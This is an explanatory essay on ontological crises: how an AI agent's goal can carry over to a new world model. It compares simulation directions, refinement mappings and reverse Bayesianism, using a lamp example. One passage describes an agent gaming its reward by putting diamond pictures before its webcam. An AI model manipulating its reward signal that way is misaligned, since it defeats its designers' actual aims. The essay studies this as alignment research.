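# Should a new world model simulate the old one, be simulated by it, or neither, when an agent's goals are carried over?

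## Goals, world models and what it means for one model to simulate another

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal is not well defined in its new model of the world. The idea comes from the study of artificial agents, whose goals designers often write as utility functions. A utility function gives every possible state of the world a number, with higher numbers for better states. In practice it is defined on the agent's world model, which specifies the possible states, the observation each state gives, and what each action can lead to. Much of the literature calls such a model an "ontology", which is where the crisis gets its name. An agent that learns may find a better model. If the new model contains different states, the old utility function gives them no numbers, and the agent has to work out what its goal means in the new terms before it can plan.

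de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent schooled in classical physics. Its goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. In classical physics the movement of atoms fixes the temperature, so a programmer can write the goal as a function of how the atoms move. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. It now predicts its environment better than before. Yet it cannot compare two courses of action, because the comparison needs a utility for each state that the actions might bring about, and the function accepts only arrangements of classical atoms. In symbols, the goal is a function U: O → ℝ from the states of the old model O to the real numbers, and a state of the new model N is not a valid input.

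One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal in terms of observations, which stay the same when the model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, does this by maximising the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may seek to manipulate. *Ontology identification*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who wants an agent to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond and rewards it for pictures of diamonds on its webcam. The agent responds by putting pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam.

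Keeping the old model works no better. The same entry describes a diamond-making agent that can only consider universes made of classical atoms, with diamond defined as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Quantum experiments cannot lead this agent to quantum theory, so its simplest remaining explanation is an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The agent would then try to make diamond in the universe outside that imaginary computer. The common-sense alternative is to decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons, and carry on. The entry calls this task the utility rebinding problem and lists it as open. Even the common-sense answer requires a decision about values, because the old goal doesn't settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts, which has six protons but two more neutrons than ordinary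 carbon.

de Blanc proposes to carry the goal over with a translation map, a function φ: N → O that sends each new state to an old one. The new state n then inherits the utility U(φ(n)). The map may also be random, in which case n receives the average of several old utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Almost any map produces some utility function on the new states, though, and many of the results are absurd. A map that sent every quantum state to a classical state with the right temperature would leave the agent satisfied with anything.

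When a goal is translated into a new model, the change of model should not change the goal's effect, as Pärnpuu (2016) argues in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*. Agreement between the models about observations does not ensure this. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that two models can make exactly the same predictions with radically different internal structures, and that mathematical guarantees that concepts will carry over have been lacking. Carrying a goal across therefore requires a relation between the models' states, and computer scientists have had a candidate since about 1970.

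### Transition systems and simulation

World models of the kind described above are what computer scientists call transition systems. *A Simpler Alternative* (Gleizer, Madnani and Mazo, 2022) defines a transition system as having six parts: states, initial states, actions, observations, a function that gives each state its observation, and transitions. Each transition consists of a state, an action and a state to which that action can lead. If an action has several possible results, the system contains one transition for each.

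Take two transition systems A and B with the same actions and observations. B simulates A if there is a relation R, that is, a set of pairs each made of one state of A and one state of B, that meets three conditions:

- R pairs every initial state of A with some initial state of B;
- paired states give the same observation;
- whenever R pairs a with b, and some action can lead from a to a′, the same action can lead from b to some b′ that R pairs with a′.

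Gleizer and Mazo (2020), in *Towards Traffic Bisimulation of Linear Periodic Event-Triggered Controllers*, state these conditions for systems without actions. *Countdown games, and simulation on (succinct) one-counter nets* (2020) gives a version with actions but no observations. A world model needs both actions and observations. The second paper also describes simulation as a game between Attacker and Defender. Attacker makes a step in A, Defender must answer with a step in B under the same action, and play continues from the two states reached. B simulates A when Defender, starting from suitable initial states, can always answer with a step that also gives a matching observation.

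The notation A ≼ B means that B simulates A, so B can match every step of A. When an agent replaces an old model O with a new model N, O ≼ N means that the new model simulates the old one, and N ≼ O means that the old model simulates the new one.

In the technical sense, one system simulates another if it has at least the other's behaviours, as *Path category for free* (2018) puts it. In ordinary speech, by contrast, the simulator is the simplified copy, as a flight simulator is of a flight. Under the technical definition, either the real system or the simplified one can be the simulator, depending on whose steps need matching. The history *where simulation came from* (2025) goes back to handwritten memos of 1970 and 1971 by the computer scientist Robin Milner, who was studying programs that store their data in an unnatural form for the sake of efficiency. In his account, the real program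 simulates an ideal program that nobody wrote, and if the ideal program is correct, so is the real one. Gleizer and Mazo instead build a finite model of a physical control system. The model can produce every sequence of outputs that the control system can (plus some that it cannot), so the simplified model simulates the real system.

Milner (1971), in *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, notes that simulation is a quasi-ordering: every system simulates itself, and if N simulates O and a still newer model simulates N, then the newest model simulates O. So if we require simulation in one fixed direction, we only need to check each new model against the one before it.

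A bisimulation is a single relation R that is a simulation in both directions. R meets the three conditions from A to B, and the same pairs, reversed, meet them from B to A. This is stronger than mutual simulation, where each system simulates the other but each direction can use a different relation.

All of these relations depend only on which steps are possible, not on how likely they are. A model in which an action succeeds 99 times in 100 has the same possible steps as one in which it succeeds half the time, so plain simulation does not distinguish them. De Blanc's models, however, do include probabilities.

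### A lamp and four successors

A small example shows how the directions of simulation differ. The old model O describes a lamp with one action, pressing a switch. Its initial state is observed as "waiting". A press can lead to the state *on*, observed as on, or to the state *off*, observed as off, and nothing happens after that. Each of the four possible successor models below has its own "waiting" state, which any simulation must pair with O's.

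**In N1, a press always lights the lamp.** N1 has only one step, from waiting to on, and O has a step from waiting to on under the same action. Neither model has a step from on, so the old model O simulates the new model N1, written N1 ≼ O. O also has a step from waiting to off, but N1 has no step to a state observed as off, so N1 does not simulate O.

In N2, a press leaves the lamp on, off or broken. "Broken" is a new state with its own observation, such as a cracked bulb. N2 can match both of O's steps, to on and to off, so the new model simulates the old one (O ≼ N2). The old model does not simulate the new one, because N2 also has a step to broken and O has no state with that observation.

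**In N3, a press leaves the lamp on or broken.** O's step to off has no match in N3, so N3 does not simulate O. N3's step to broken has no match in O, so O does not simulate N3. In both models a press can leave the lamp on, but one shared outcome is not enough for a simulation in either direction.

**In N4, a press leaves the lamp on, unplugged or burnt out, and the last two both look off.** Let R pair waiting with waiting, on with on, and O's off state with both unplugged and burnt out. The observations agree in every pair. The step to on in each model matches the step to on in the other. O's step to off matches either N4's step to unplugged or its step to burnt out, and both of those steps match O's step to off. R is therefore a simulation in both directions, which makes it a bisimulation, even though N4 has more states than O.

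The last result depends on the models ending after one press. Suppose instead that further presses are possible, and that in O a lamp that is off may come on at the next press, while in N4 an unplugged or burnt-out lamp stays off after any number of presses. N4 then no longer simulates O, because it has no state that looks off and can match O's step from off to on. O still simulates N4, because the lamp in O may also stay off. Whether a new distinction is harmless therefore depends on which later actions the models include.

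Another variation shows why requiring one relation that works in both directions is stronger than requiring a separate simulation in each direction. Suppose that in the smaller model a first press always turns the lamp on and a second press always turns it off. The enlarged model adds a second way for the lamp to be on, in which the switch has jammed and no further press is possible. The enlarged model can match every step of the smaller one by ignoring the jammed state. The smaller model can also match every step of the enlarged one by pairing the jammed state with its ordinary on state, since the jammed state has no further steps to match. Each model therefore simulates the other, but there is no bisimulation between them. A bisimulation would have to pair the jammed state with the ordinary on state, and the jammed state cannot match the press that is possible from the ordinary one.

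Gleizer and colleagues use a variant, alternating simulation, that reverses some of these conclusions. They treat control as a game in which the agent chooses the action and the environment chooses the result. For B to be an alternating simulation of A, B must have an action to match each action of A, while A must have a result to match each result that B allows. The lamp has only one action, so only the results matter. N1 is an alternating simulation of O because its one result, on, is also a result in O. It does not simulate O in the ordinary sense, because it cannot match the step to off. An agent with a plan that copes with everything O allows can keep using it in N1, so control engineers want the new model to be an alternating simulation of the old one. The symbol ≼, with no subscript, always stands for ordinary simulation.

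### What each direction gives a goal

Suppose the agent wants light, so its goal assigns a utility of 1 to the state "on" and 0 to the state "off". A simulation pairs states of the old model with states of the new one, and these pairs suggest what utilities to give the new states.

| New model | Simulation | Utilities that its results inherit | Old result with no counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | O simulates N1 | on 1 | off |
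| N2 | N2 simulates O | on 1, off 0, broken none | none |
| N3 | neither | on 1, broken none | off |
| N4 | bisimulation | on 1, unplugged 0, burnt out 0 | none |

If the old model O simulates the new model N, every state of N that the agent can reach has a counterpart in O from which to inherit a value. Each initial state of N has a counterpart, and if a state has one, so does every state one step later, because O can match the step. The agent therefore never reaches a state that its old goal leaves without a value, so for planning purposes the ontological crisis does not arise.

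This holds with two reservations. First, a new state may have several old counterparts with different values. For example, an agent that moves from N4 to O merges unplugged and burnt out into off. If it used to mind a burnt-out lamp more than an unplugged one, off has two candidate values, and the agent still needs a translation map to pick one or average them, even though the old model simulates the new one. Second, a goal may lose its object. An agent that wanted darkness, with off worth 1 and on worth 0, can translate its goal into N1, but the only result of a press is then worth 0. Pärnpuu uses the term "warrantless goal" for a case of this kind, in which someone instructs a system to find a sister they don't have.

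If the new model simulates the old one, then by the same argument every reachable old state has a counterpart in the new model, so whatever the agent was aiming at or trying to avoid is still there. But the new model may also have states with no old counterpart, such as the broken lamp in N2. Suppose that a press gives on with probability 0.7, off with probability 0.2 and broken with probability 0.1, and write u for the missing utility of broken. The expected utility of a press is 0.7 + 0.1u. If the alternative is worth 0, the agent should press when u is above −7 and refrain when u is below −7. The old goal settles every comparison between on and off, but without a value for u it does not determine whether the agent should press the switch.

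N3 has both gaps, since an old state has vanished and a new one has no value, though "on" still has an obvious counterpart. N4 has neither gap, and the new states that divide an old state each take its value. This is right only if the agent has no reason to care whether a lamp is unplugged or burnt out.

### The question of a conservativeness condition

A conservativeness condition is a test for a change of model, meant to ensure that verdicts on matters the old model could express stay the same. The name comes from "conservative extensions" in logic. If the test uses simulation, which model should have to simulate the other before the agent accepts the new model and carries its goal over? There are four possible answers: the new model must simulate the old (O ≼ N), the old must simulate the new (N ≼ O), both must hold, or neither is necessary. De Blanc's criterion for choosing a translation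 map is two-way, as in the third answer.

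## Requiring the new model to simulate the old one

The case for requiring O ≼ N starts from the common expectation that a better scientific theory should recover what the old one got right. Under this requirement, every reachable state of the old model has a counterpart in the new one, so the agent never has to drop a goal because its object has disappeared.

### Post's correspondence principle

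The philosopher of science Heinz Post defended this expectation in a 1971 paper subtitled "In Praise of Conservative Induction" and called it the General Correspondence Principle. French and Kamminga (1993) reprinted the paper with fifteen essays about it in *Correspondence, Invariance and Heuristics*. Hartmann (2002), in *On correspondence*, reports that the principle requires an acceptable new theory to turn into its predecessor under the conditions in which tests have confirmed the predecessor well. Special relativity, for instance, gives almost the same results as classical mechanics for slow-moving bodies. One of Post's favourite examples is the periodic table, which kept its ordering of the elements when quantum mechanics replaced the earlier account of what atoms are.

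Post's principle covers only the well-confirmed part of the old theory. In symbols, S* = T(L|Q), where S* is that part, L is the new theory, Q is a restricting condition such as low speed, and T translates the new theory's vocabulary into the old one's. For world models, let O* be the part of the old model that experience has confirmed. Post's formula makes O* equivalent to a restricted part of N, so N can match every step of O*. The principle therefore supports O* ≼ N but not O ≼ N, because O may also contain possibilities that nobody has tested.

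In another respect, Post's principle is stricter than simulation. An old theory's successes include what it correctly ruled out, but O ≼ N preserves only what the old model allowed. A model in which any action can lead to any observation simulates every old model with the same actions and observations, yet it is useless for planning. The model would fail Post's principle because no condition like "low speed" recovers the old theory's predictions from it.

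Post meant the principle both as a description of the history of science and as a rule for judging theories. He held that quantum mechanics, which does not strictly reduce to classical mechanics, was the only successor theory in 300 years that had clearly failed it. He blamed the failure on quantum mechanics being incomplete, and recommended the "wastepaper basket" for theories that fail. If De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent followed this advice strictly, it would have to refuse the better model. Hartmann adds that the successful part of an old theory may look smaller in light of the new one, as Post admitted. An agent changing models can therefore only guess which part of its old model it is entitled to keep.

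Another difficulty is that Post's principle preserves successful predictions, but an agent may care about something else. Hartmann distinguishes theories that share entities from theories that merely agree on certain results. Niels Bohr's early model of the hydrogen atom and quantum mechanics give nearly the same values for the hydrogen spectrum, although they start from very different assumptions. If an agent wanted an electron to stay in a particular orbit, the move to quantum mechanics would remove the object of its goal, even though the new theory reproduces the old one's successful numbers.

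### What a plan can still achieve

The full requirement, O ≼ N, guarantees that every sequence of observations that could occur under a plan in O can also occur under that plan in N. A plan here is any rule that chooses the next action from the observations so far. The simulation pairs each initial state of the old model with an initial state of the new model that gives the same observation, so the plan chooses the same action in both. For every result the action can have in the old model, the new model has a matching result with the same observation. The plan's next action is therefore also the same in both models, and the argument repeats at each step.

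With utilities of 1 for on and 0 for off, a plan's best case cannot get worse, but its worst case can. Suppose the agent believes that a press always lights the lamp, then learns that a press can also leave it off. The new model simulates the old one because it can still match the step to on. The best result of a press is still worth 1, but the worst has fallen from 1 to 0. If the agent later learns that a press can break the lamp, the best case is still at least 1, and the worst may fall further, depending on how bad a broken lamp is. This direction of simulation therefore does not protect an agent that judges plans by their worst results.

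The guarantee is also weak for an agent that chooses by expected utility, since simulation ignores how likely each step is. To preserve the agent's choices as well as its possibilities, we need a rule for how probabilities carry over to the new model.

### Reverse Bayesianism

Economists who study "growing awareness" have worked out such a rule. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to a set of possible states. It learns by ruling some out and raising the probabilities of the rest in proportion, which can only shrink the set. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013, first circulated in 2010 as a working paper), Karni and Vierø study how beliefs should change when the set grows. One of their examples is Columbus, who could weigh the chances of reaching India, turning back or sinking, but not the chance of finding a continent he had never heard of.

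They build states out of acts and consequences. A state specifies which consequence each available act would have, so two acts and two consequences give four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are nine states, and the original four are among them. At each stage the agent maximises expected utility, and two axioms link the stages:

- Invariant risk preferences: the agent ranks lotteries over the consequences it already knew exactly as it did before.
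- Awareness consistency: if two acts have the same results in all the new states, the agent ranks them as it ranked the corresponding acts before the discovery.

From these axioms Karni and Vierø derive two results. The utilities of the old consequences carry over unchanged, apart from the choice of scale. And for any two old states s and s′ that the agent considered possible,

π(s) / π(s′) = π\*(s) / π\*(s′),

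where π gives the probabilities before the discovery and π* the probabilities after it. The new states take their probability from the old ones in proportion, which reverses what happens in ordinary Bayesian learning.

Suppose the agent expects a press to turn the lamp on with probability 0.75 and leave it off with probability 0.25, and then discovers that a press may also break the lamp. If it gives breaking a probability of 0.2, it must still divide the remaining 0.8 three to one, so the probability of "on" becomes 0.6 and that of "off" becomes 0.2. Now consider two bets, both worth nothing if the lamp breaks. The first is worth 1 if the lamp comes on, and the second is worth 2 if it stays off. Their expected utilities were 0.75 and 0.5 before the discovery and are 0.6 and 0.4 after it, so the agent still prefers the first bet.

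The axioms do not guarantee that the agent will keep its preference between two acts if their results differ in the new state. Suppose the agent could light a candle instead, which is worth 0.7 whatever happens to the lamp. Before the discovery, it preferred to press the switch, which was worth 0.75. Now a press is worth 0.6 + 0.2u, where u is the utility of a broken lamp, and that exceeds 0.7 only if u is above 0.5. So the discovery may reverse a preference that the old model could express. This can happen without any change in the agent's values, because the agent now knows of a new risk.

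Since the ratios stay fixed, no old state with a positive probability can drop to zero. For a single decision, reverse Bayesianism contains the idea behind O ≼ N and adds that old possibilities must keep their relative weights. A matching rule covers discoveries that split old states, as happens when the agent becomes aware of a new act. The parts of a split state together keep the relative probability of the whole, but the rule doesn't determine how to divide it among them.

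### Learning that rules possibilities out

Much of what an agent learns is that something cannot happen. An agent that moves from the ordinary lamp to the model in which a press always lights it has learned something useful, but O ≼ N forbids the change. Even one of Karni and Vierø's own examples of discovery rules out a result that was once thought possible. Newtonian mechanics implied that light from a moving flashlight should travel faster than light from one at rest. Physicists found that it travels at the usual speed, which was impossible under the old theory, and that the predicted faster speed is impossible.

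*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) shows how narrow reverse Bayesianism is for this reason. It proposes a more general rule, extended Bayesianism, under which the agent first extends its old probabilities to the newly distinguished possibilities, keeping the old totals, and then conditions on the evidence as usual. For example, a patient gives diseases A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The doctor reports that C comes in two variants and that the tests exclude the second. If the patient divides C's probability equally, each variant gets 1/8. Removing the second variant leaves a total of 7/8, so the new probabilities are 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for the remaining variant of C. A is still twice as likely as B, but it is now four times as likely as C instead of twice. Piermont finds that an update under this rule satisfies reverse Bayesianism only when the evidence rules nothing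 out.

A defender of O ≼ N can answer by adopting Post's restriction, which requires N to simulate only the well-confirmed part of O. The agent may then drop a possibility that nobody has ever observed. This allows ordinary learning, but it is a serious problem for some goals, since agents often aim at things that have never happened. For example, a cure that no one has yet produced belongs to the untested part of the old model, so the restricted requirement would let the new model leave it out.

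The other answer is to apply the requirement only to the first of Piermont's two steps, in which the agent adopts an interim model that simulates the old one. In the second step, the agent deletes whatever the evidence excludes. Economists have amended reverse Bayesianism similarly. Karni and Vierø already treated the discovery that an act cannot have a particular consequence as ordinary Bayesian updating, and Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised their main result so that discovering a new consequence can itself rule out old states. Probability ratios then stay fixed among the remaining states. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, Francetich and Schipper (2025) apply this to a buyer who has not thought of all the costs that a contractor might face. The contractor may tell her about the costs she has missed, but she also learns something about the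 contractor's own costs from its decision to tell her. Francetich and Schipper therefore apply the rule only to the cost levels that she cannot rule out.

Unless the two-step version limits deletions, it allows any change of model. The interim model could consist of O and N side by side, which simulates O, and the agent could then delete O, leaving only N. Shaffer finds a suitable limit in the correspondence principle itself, which on his analysis includes the conservative requirement that the new theory be the smallest revision that removes the old theory's empirical failures. An agent that followed this rule would delete a possibility only when its observations required it to.

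Even with that limit, the old probabilities may constrain the new ones very little. Suppose the agent discovers that there are two kinds of bulb, A and B, and learns at the same time that its own bulb is of kind B. Its old probability of 0.75 that the bulb is on might split into 0.70 for kind A and 0.05 for kind B, while all of the 0.25 for off goes to kind B. Conditioning on kind B then lowers the probability of on to 0.05/0.30, or one in six. A different split could have raised it. Piermont shows that when the evidence concerns an entirely new dimension, extended Bayesianism requires only that anything that had zero probability before still has zero probability. Piermont calls such discoveries paradigm shifts, and these are the changes where an agent would most want a conservativeness condition.

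### New states without a value

O ≼ N doesn't assign values to new states such as the broken lamp, and neither does reverse Bayesianism. The axiom on risk preferences covers only consequences the agent already knew, so it doesn't constrain u, the utility of a broken lamp. The formula doesn't fix the probability of "broken" either. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory has a similar gap, since it doesn't tell an agent what probabilities to start with.

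In later work, Karni and Vierø (2016) model an agent that expects to learn of things it cannot yet imagine, and that assigns a utility to consequences it cannot describe and that may not even exist. Such an agent can act sensibly before a discovery, for example by avoiding experiments if it expects surprises to be bad. After the discovery, however, it has to value a particular new state, such as a cracked bulb, and its attitude to surprises in general is a poor guide to that value.

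The probability of a surprise is easier to estimate than its value. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies rules for predicting novelty, the oldest of which dates to Augustus De Morgan in 1838. After T trials, De Morgan's rule gives a probability of 1/(T + 1) to an outcome never seen before, and gives each known outcome the number of times it has occurred divided by T + 1. If 19 presses have lit the lamp 15 times and left it off 4 times, the probabilities for the next press are 0.75 for on, 0.20 for off and 0.05 for something new. If the bulb breaks on that press, the probabilities of on and off fall to 15/21 and 4/21, still in the ratio of 15 to 4. De Morgan's rule thus satisfies reverse Bayesianism, as do its best-known generalisations, but Schipper shows that some other reasonable-looking rules do not.

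A defender can also say that a conservativeness condition concerns only what the old model could express, so it need not assign values to new states. That is fair, but the old model could express the choice between the switch and the candle, and the agent cannot settle that choice without u.

Richer models have a similar drawback in research on learning human values. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider an AI system that learns a person's values from their feedback, when the person may misjudge what the system has done. Their "belief model" specifies the features the person cares about, the degree to which each possible course of events has them, the degree to which the person believes they are present after a given observation, and the allowed ways of assigning value to them. One belief model covers another if, for every assignment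 the second allows, the first allows one that gives the same value to every course of events and the same feedback on every observation. The covering model can therefore express every goal the covered model can.

Covering runs in the same direction as O ≼ N, since the richer model must match whatever the poorer one contains. But covering matches assignments of value, whereas simulation matches steps. Both belief models describe the same courses of events, so covering compares how they express a goal, not how the world changes. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model leaves at least as much about the person's values undetermined as the model it covers. In one of their examples, a robot hand has to press a button in a two-by-two grid, which the person sees only from below. The person values a scene and its mirror image equally. A model that allows the two scenes to have different values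 covers the person's own model, but the feedback cannot show that the values are equal because the scenes look the same from below. A model that builds in the symmetry also covers the person's model, and with it the feedback fully determines the person's values. The richer model therefore needs some constraint on the values of the states it adds, as well as the ability to express the old goal.

### When becoming aware changes what is likely

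Some philosophers reject reverse Bayesianism even for discoveries that rule nothing out. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (Steele and Stefánsson 2021) illustrates the rule with someone who wonders whether the local cinema is showing a French or a German film, and whether it is a thriller or a comedy. They then realise that the language may be easy or difficult, which splits the old possibilities, or that the film may be a drama, which adds new ones. If German was twice as likely as French before, the rule requires it to still be twice as likely, which seems right at first.

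This requirement can go wrong in a variation on the example. Suppose the person believes that the cinema prefers films in easy language and that thrillers tend to have easier dialogue than comedies. Once they think of difficulty, they have a reason to consider a thriller more likely relative to a comedy, without learning anything about tonight's film. Piermont describes a similar case, in which a card player thinks an opponent is probably irrational because the opponent's moves make no sense under the rules. The player then discovers that the game has two variants, which immediately makes irrationality seem less likely.

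Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the rule is not a general requirement of rationality. In their view, awareness growth replaces the old set of possibilities with an entirely new one, and the agent may come to understand any of its old propositions differently, so there is no clear line between the beliefs that the discovery affects and those it doesn't. They accept that the rule is compelling under its defenders' assumptions, such as Karni and Vierø's assumption that the old and new states exclude one another.

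Anna Mahtani (2021) gives a different kind of counterexample to reverse Bayesianism. You are staying in a flat that your friend Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give a probability of 0.5 to the landlord and 0.5 to Bob, and so also 0.5 to the singer being a tenant. Then it occurs to you that there may be a second tenant. Under the rule, the landlord must remain exactly as likely as Bob and exactly as likely as "a tenant". Bob and "a tenant" must then remain equally likely, which leaves a probability of zero for the second tenant, so you can't take the new possibility seriously. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds by dividing awareness growth into two stages. The agent first revises its set of possibilities and only then extends its probabilities to the new set. Roussos concludes from Mahtani's cases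 that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule like reverse Bayesianism for the second.

The film and card examples don't count against plain simulation, because they only change how likely the old possibilities are, and O ≼ N allows any such change. Mahtani's case is harder for it. Suppose you were hoping that the singer was "the tenant, Bob". In the new model that old state has two possible counterparts, Bob singing and the other tenant singing, and from outside the door both sound like a voice in the shower. The new model simulates the old one whichever counterpart we pair with the old state, so the requirement doesn't settle whether your hope is now for Bob or for the other tenant, a stranger.

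## Requiring the old model to simulate the new one

The opposite requirement, N ≼ O, is that the old model must be able to match every step of the new one. The new model may then rule out behavior that the old one allowed, but it may not add any. Engineers who verify software and circuits rely on this direction because it lets them prove that a complicated system is safe by studying a simpler description of it.

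### Refinement in software verification

In *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Abadi and Lamport (1988) say that a detailed specification of a system implements a more abstract one if the abstract one allows every externally visible behaviour that the detailed one allows. Jim Saxe, in a review at the front of the paper, gives the example of a client who orders a box containing a certain circuit. The fabricator delivers a block of epoxy with the right number of wires sticking out but a different circuit inside. The client cannot detect the substitution without breaking the block open, provided that the ordered circuit could have produced any signals the delivered one produces. The delivered circuit need not be able to do everything the ordered one could.

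The usual proof that one specification implements another relies on a refinement mapping, a function from the states of the detailed specification to the states of the abstract one. It must meet four conditions:

- each state looks the same from outside as the state it maps to;
- initial states map to initial states;
- each step of the detailed specification maps either to a step of the abstract one or to no change at all;
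- complete behaviours keep any promises the abstract specification makes about what will eventually happen.

If N is the detailed specification and O the abstract one, the first three conditions make O simulate N, except that they allow steps that change nothing. A refinement mapping also maps new states to old ones, as de Blanc's translation map does, so it can carry utilities over to the new model. It is harder to abuse than an arbitrary translation map. For example, a map that sends every quantum state to a classical state with the right temperature fails the first condition if any of those quantum states gives a different thermometer reading.

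The allowance for steps that change nothing matters because a detailed model often has finer time steps. *Refinement in State-Based Formalisms* (Lamport, 1996) gives the example of a clock that displays hours and minutes. Taping over the minutes makes it an hour clock, although 59 of every 60 steps leave the visible display unchanged. An agent that moves from a model with hourly steps to one with one-minute steps needs the same allowance.

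Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, build a simple model from a detailed one by grouping the states of a program into a smaller number of abstract states. The abstract model can step from one group to another whenever some state in the first group can step to some state in the second. Every path through the program therefore corresponds to a path through the abstract model, and any property of the right form that holds on all abstract paths also holds on all paths of the program. They used this method to verify a circuit with more than 10^1300 reachable states.

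One of their smaller examples is a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers. Checking it directly was not feasible, so they replaced one factor and the result with their remainders after division by 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32. These divisors share no common factors, and their product is 110,880. That is more than the 65,536 possible outputs, so the five remainders together determine the output. The check took just under half an hour on a computer of the time.

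### Why guarantees carry over

If O simulates N, any plan that avoids a bad outcome in every run of O also avoids it in every run of N.

The proof is the earlier argument about plans with the two models exchanged. The plan starts with the same action in both models, and O can match any result that action has in N. The same holds at every later step, so every run of N under the plan has a matching run in O. If a run of N reached a bad state, its matching run in O would reach one at the same step. No run of O under this plan reaches a bad state, so no run of N does either.

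The proof assumes that paired states agree on what counts as bad. They agree automatically if the bad outcome appears in the observations. Otherwise someone has to decide how to interpret the new states in the old model's terms, which simulation does not determine. Abadi and Lamport give the example of two specifications for a register, one with the integer −3 as its initial value and the other with the bits 1111100. Whether the second implements the first depends on how the bits represent numbers. They stand for −3 under one convention for negative numbers and −4 under another.

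The same actions must also stay available. Simulation allows N to have fewer steps than O, or even none. If the switch has jammed, a plan to keep pressing it until the lamp lights avoids bad states only because it can't start. When the agent chooses the action and the environment determines the result, we need a different relation, such as the alternating simulation described earlier. Abadi and Lamport's *Composing Specifications* also depends on a precise distinction between a system and its environment. New actions are less of a problem. If the agent has only just thought of lighting a candle, O has no matching action, but the old plans never use a candle, so we can compare the models on the old actions alone.

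The properties that carry over most easily are what Abadi and Lamport call safety properties, which assert that something bad does not happen. Liveness properties assert that something good eventually happens, and the fourth condition on refinement mappings protects these. For example, suppose a faulty clock runs from 3:00 to 3:59 and then returns to 3:00, forever. An hour clock may stand still at any step, so with its minutes covered, the faulty clock meets the first three conditions for being an hour clock and fails only the fourth.

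A claim that something *can* happen may be true in the old model but false in the new one. Clarke and colleagues point out that their abstract models contain extra behaviours, so a path in the abstract model may have no counterpart in the program. To show that a program cannot get stuck, they advise proving the stronger claim that it always makes progress. An agent can follow the same advice. "The lamp can come on" may stop being true when the model changes, but "the lamp always comes on within three presses under this plan" stays true as long as the presses remain possible.

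Even then, a guarantee covers only what the specification states. The multiplier's specification required it to give the right remainder or to signal that the result was too large to store, so a circuit that always signalled an overflow would have passed. Clarke and colleagues noticed this and ruled out such a circuit with another check, which used the approximate size of the numbers.

N ≼ O is also stricter than this purpose requires. Abadi and Lamport describe two systems that each display ten arbitrary values in sequence. One chooses all ten before displaying any, and the other chooses each value as it displays it. An observer couldn't tell them apart. Suppose an agent believes that a sealed envelope already contains the ten numbers for a lottery, then learns that someone draws each number on the spot. Its old plans are as safe as before, because the possible sequences are the same. Yet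 O does not simulate N, because each initial state of O has one list in the envelope, and the draw can differ from that list at the first number.

Abadi and Lamport repair such cases by adding a variable to the detailed specification. This variable makes the choice earlier without changing anything visible. Panagiotis Manolios, another computer scientist, avoids the problem by defining refinement through a form of simulation that allows steps in which nothing changes. He proves that a refinement map then always exists. His approach doesn't help the lottery agent, because its models still fail to match step by step.

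### The worst case on the lamp

In the original lamp model, a press can leave the lamp on, worth 1, or off, worth 0, so the worst case is 0. If O simulates N, every result of a press in N is also a result in O, so the worst case in N cannot be lower than in O. The worst case rises to 1 if the agent learns that a press always lights the lamp, and stays at 0 if it learns that a press never does.

The best case can get worse, however. If a press never lights the lamp, the best case falls from 1 to 0. Expected utility also falls to 0, from 0.75 if the agent gave "on" a probability of 0.75. O ≼ N gives the opposite protection, keeping the best case from falling.

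Longer plans have the same protection, by the argument about matching runs, if each new state takes the utility of the old state it matches. A refinement mapping makes this simple because it gives every new state a single old counterpart. A simulation may pair a new state with several old states of different value, and the agent must then avoid picking a value below the one in the matching run.

This direction suits an agent that judges plans by their worst results or works under a fixed limit. Suppose the operators of a chemical plant have used the old model to prove that a control plan never lets the pressure exceed a certain level. If the old model simulates the new one, they don't have to repeat the proof, provided pressure means the same thing in both models. The guarantee also holds through a series of such changes, because simulation is transitive. The old model may have been too pessimistic,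 and the agent may have avoided safe plans as a result, but a cautious agent can tolerate that mistake more easily than accepting an unsafe plan.

The agent's choices can still change. In the choice between the switch and the candle, an agent that looks only at worst cases prefers the candle, which is worth 0.7, to the switch, which is worth 0 in the worst case. Once it learns that a press always lights the lamp, it prefers the switch, which is now worth 1. *Extension & Universality* (2015), a blog post that compares a change of ontology to adding a variable to a statistical model, suggests a stricter test. An agent should want only changes that, when projected onto the old ontology, leave its optimal choices the same. The post adds that this idea still needs to be stated precisely. Applied literally, the test would stop the agent from learning that its switch is reliable, so preserving guarantees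 seems the more reasonable aim.

### An agent that never leaves its ontology

Some agents meet the requirement automatically. De Blanc discusses agents that may upgrade or replace their ontology, but designers could instead write an agent's prior in the same terms as its utility function. The prior is the set of probabilities that the agent initially gives to all the hypotheses it can ever consider. Evidence can make some of these hypotheses more likely and exclude others, but it cannot introduce a state that the prior left out. If O contains everything the prior allows, every later model is O with some possibilities removed, so O simulates it. Every state has had a utility from the beginning, so an ontological crisis never occurs.

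If such an agent meets observations that its designers did not foresee, and its prior is too limited to express a hypothesis that predicts them well, it becomes more and more confused. If the prior is rich enough, the agent builds a model of them out of the old materials, like the diamond-making agent that explained quantum experiments by a giant computer made of classical atoms. The utility function applies without change in both cases, but it may no longer correspond to reality in the way its designers meant.

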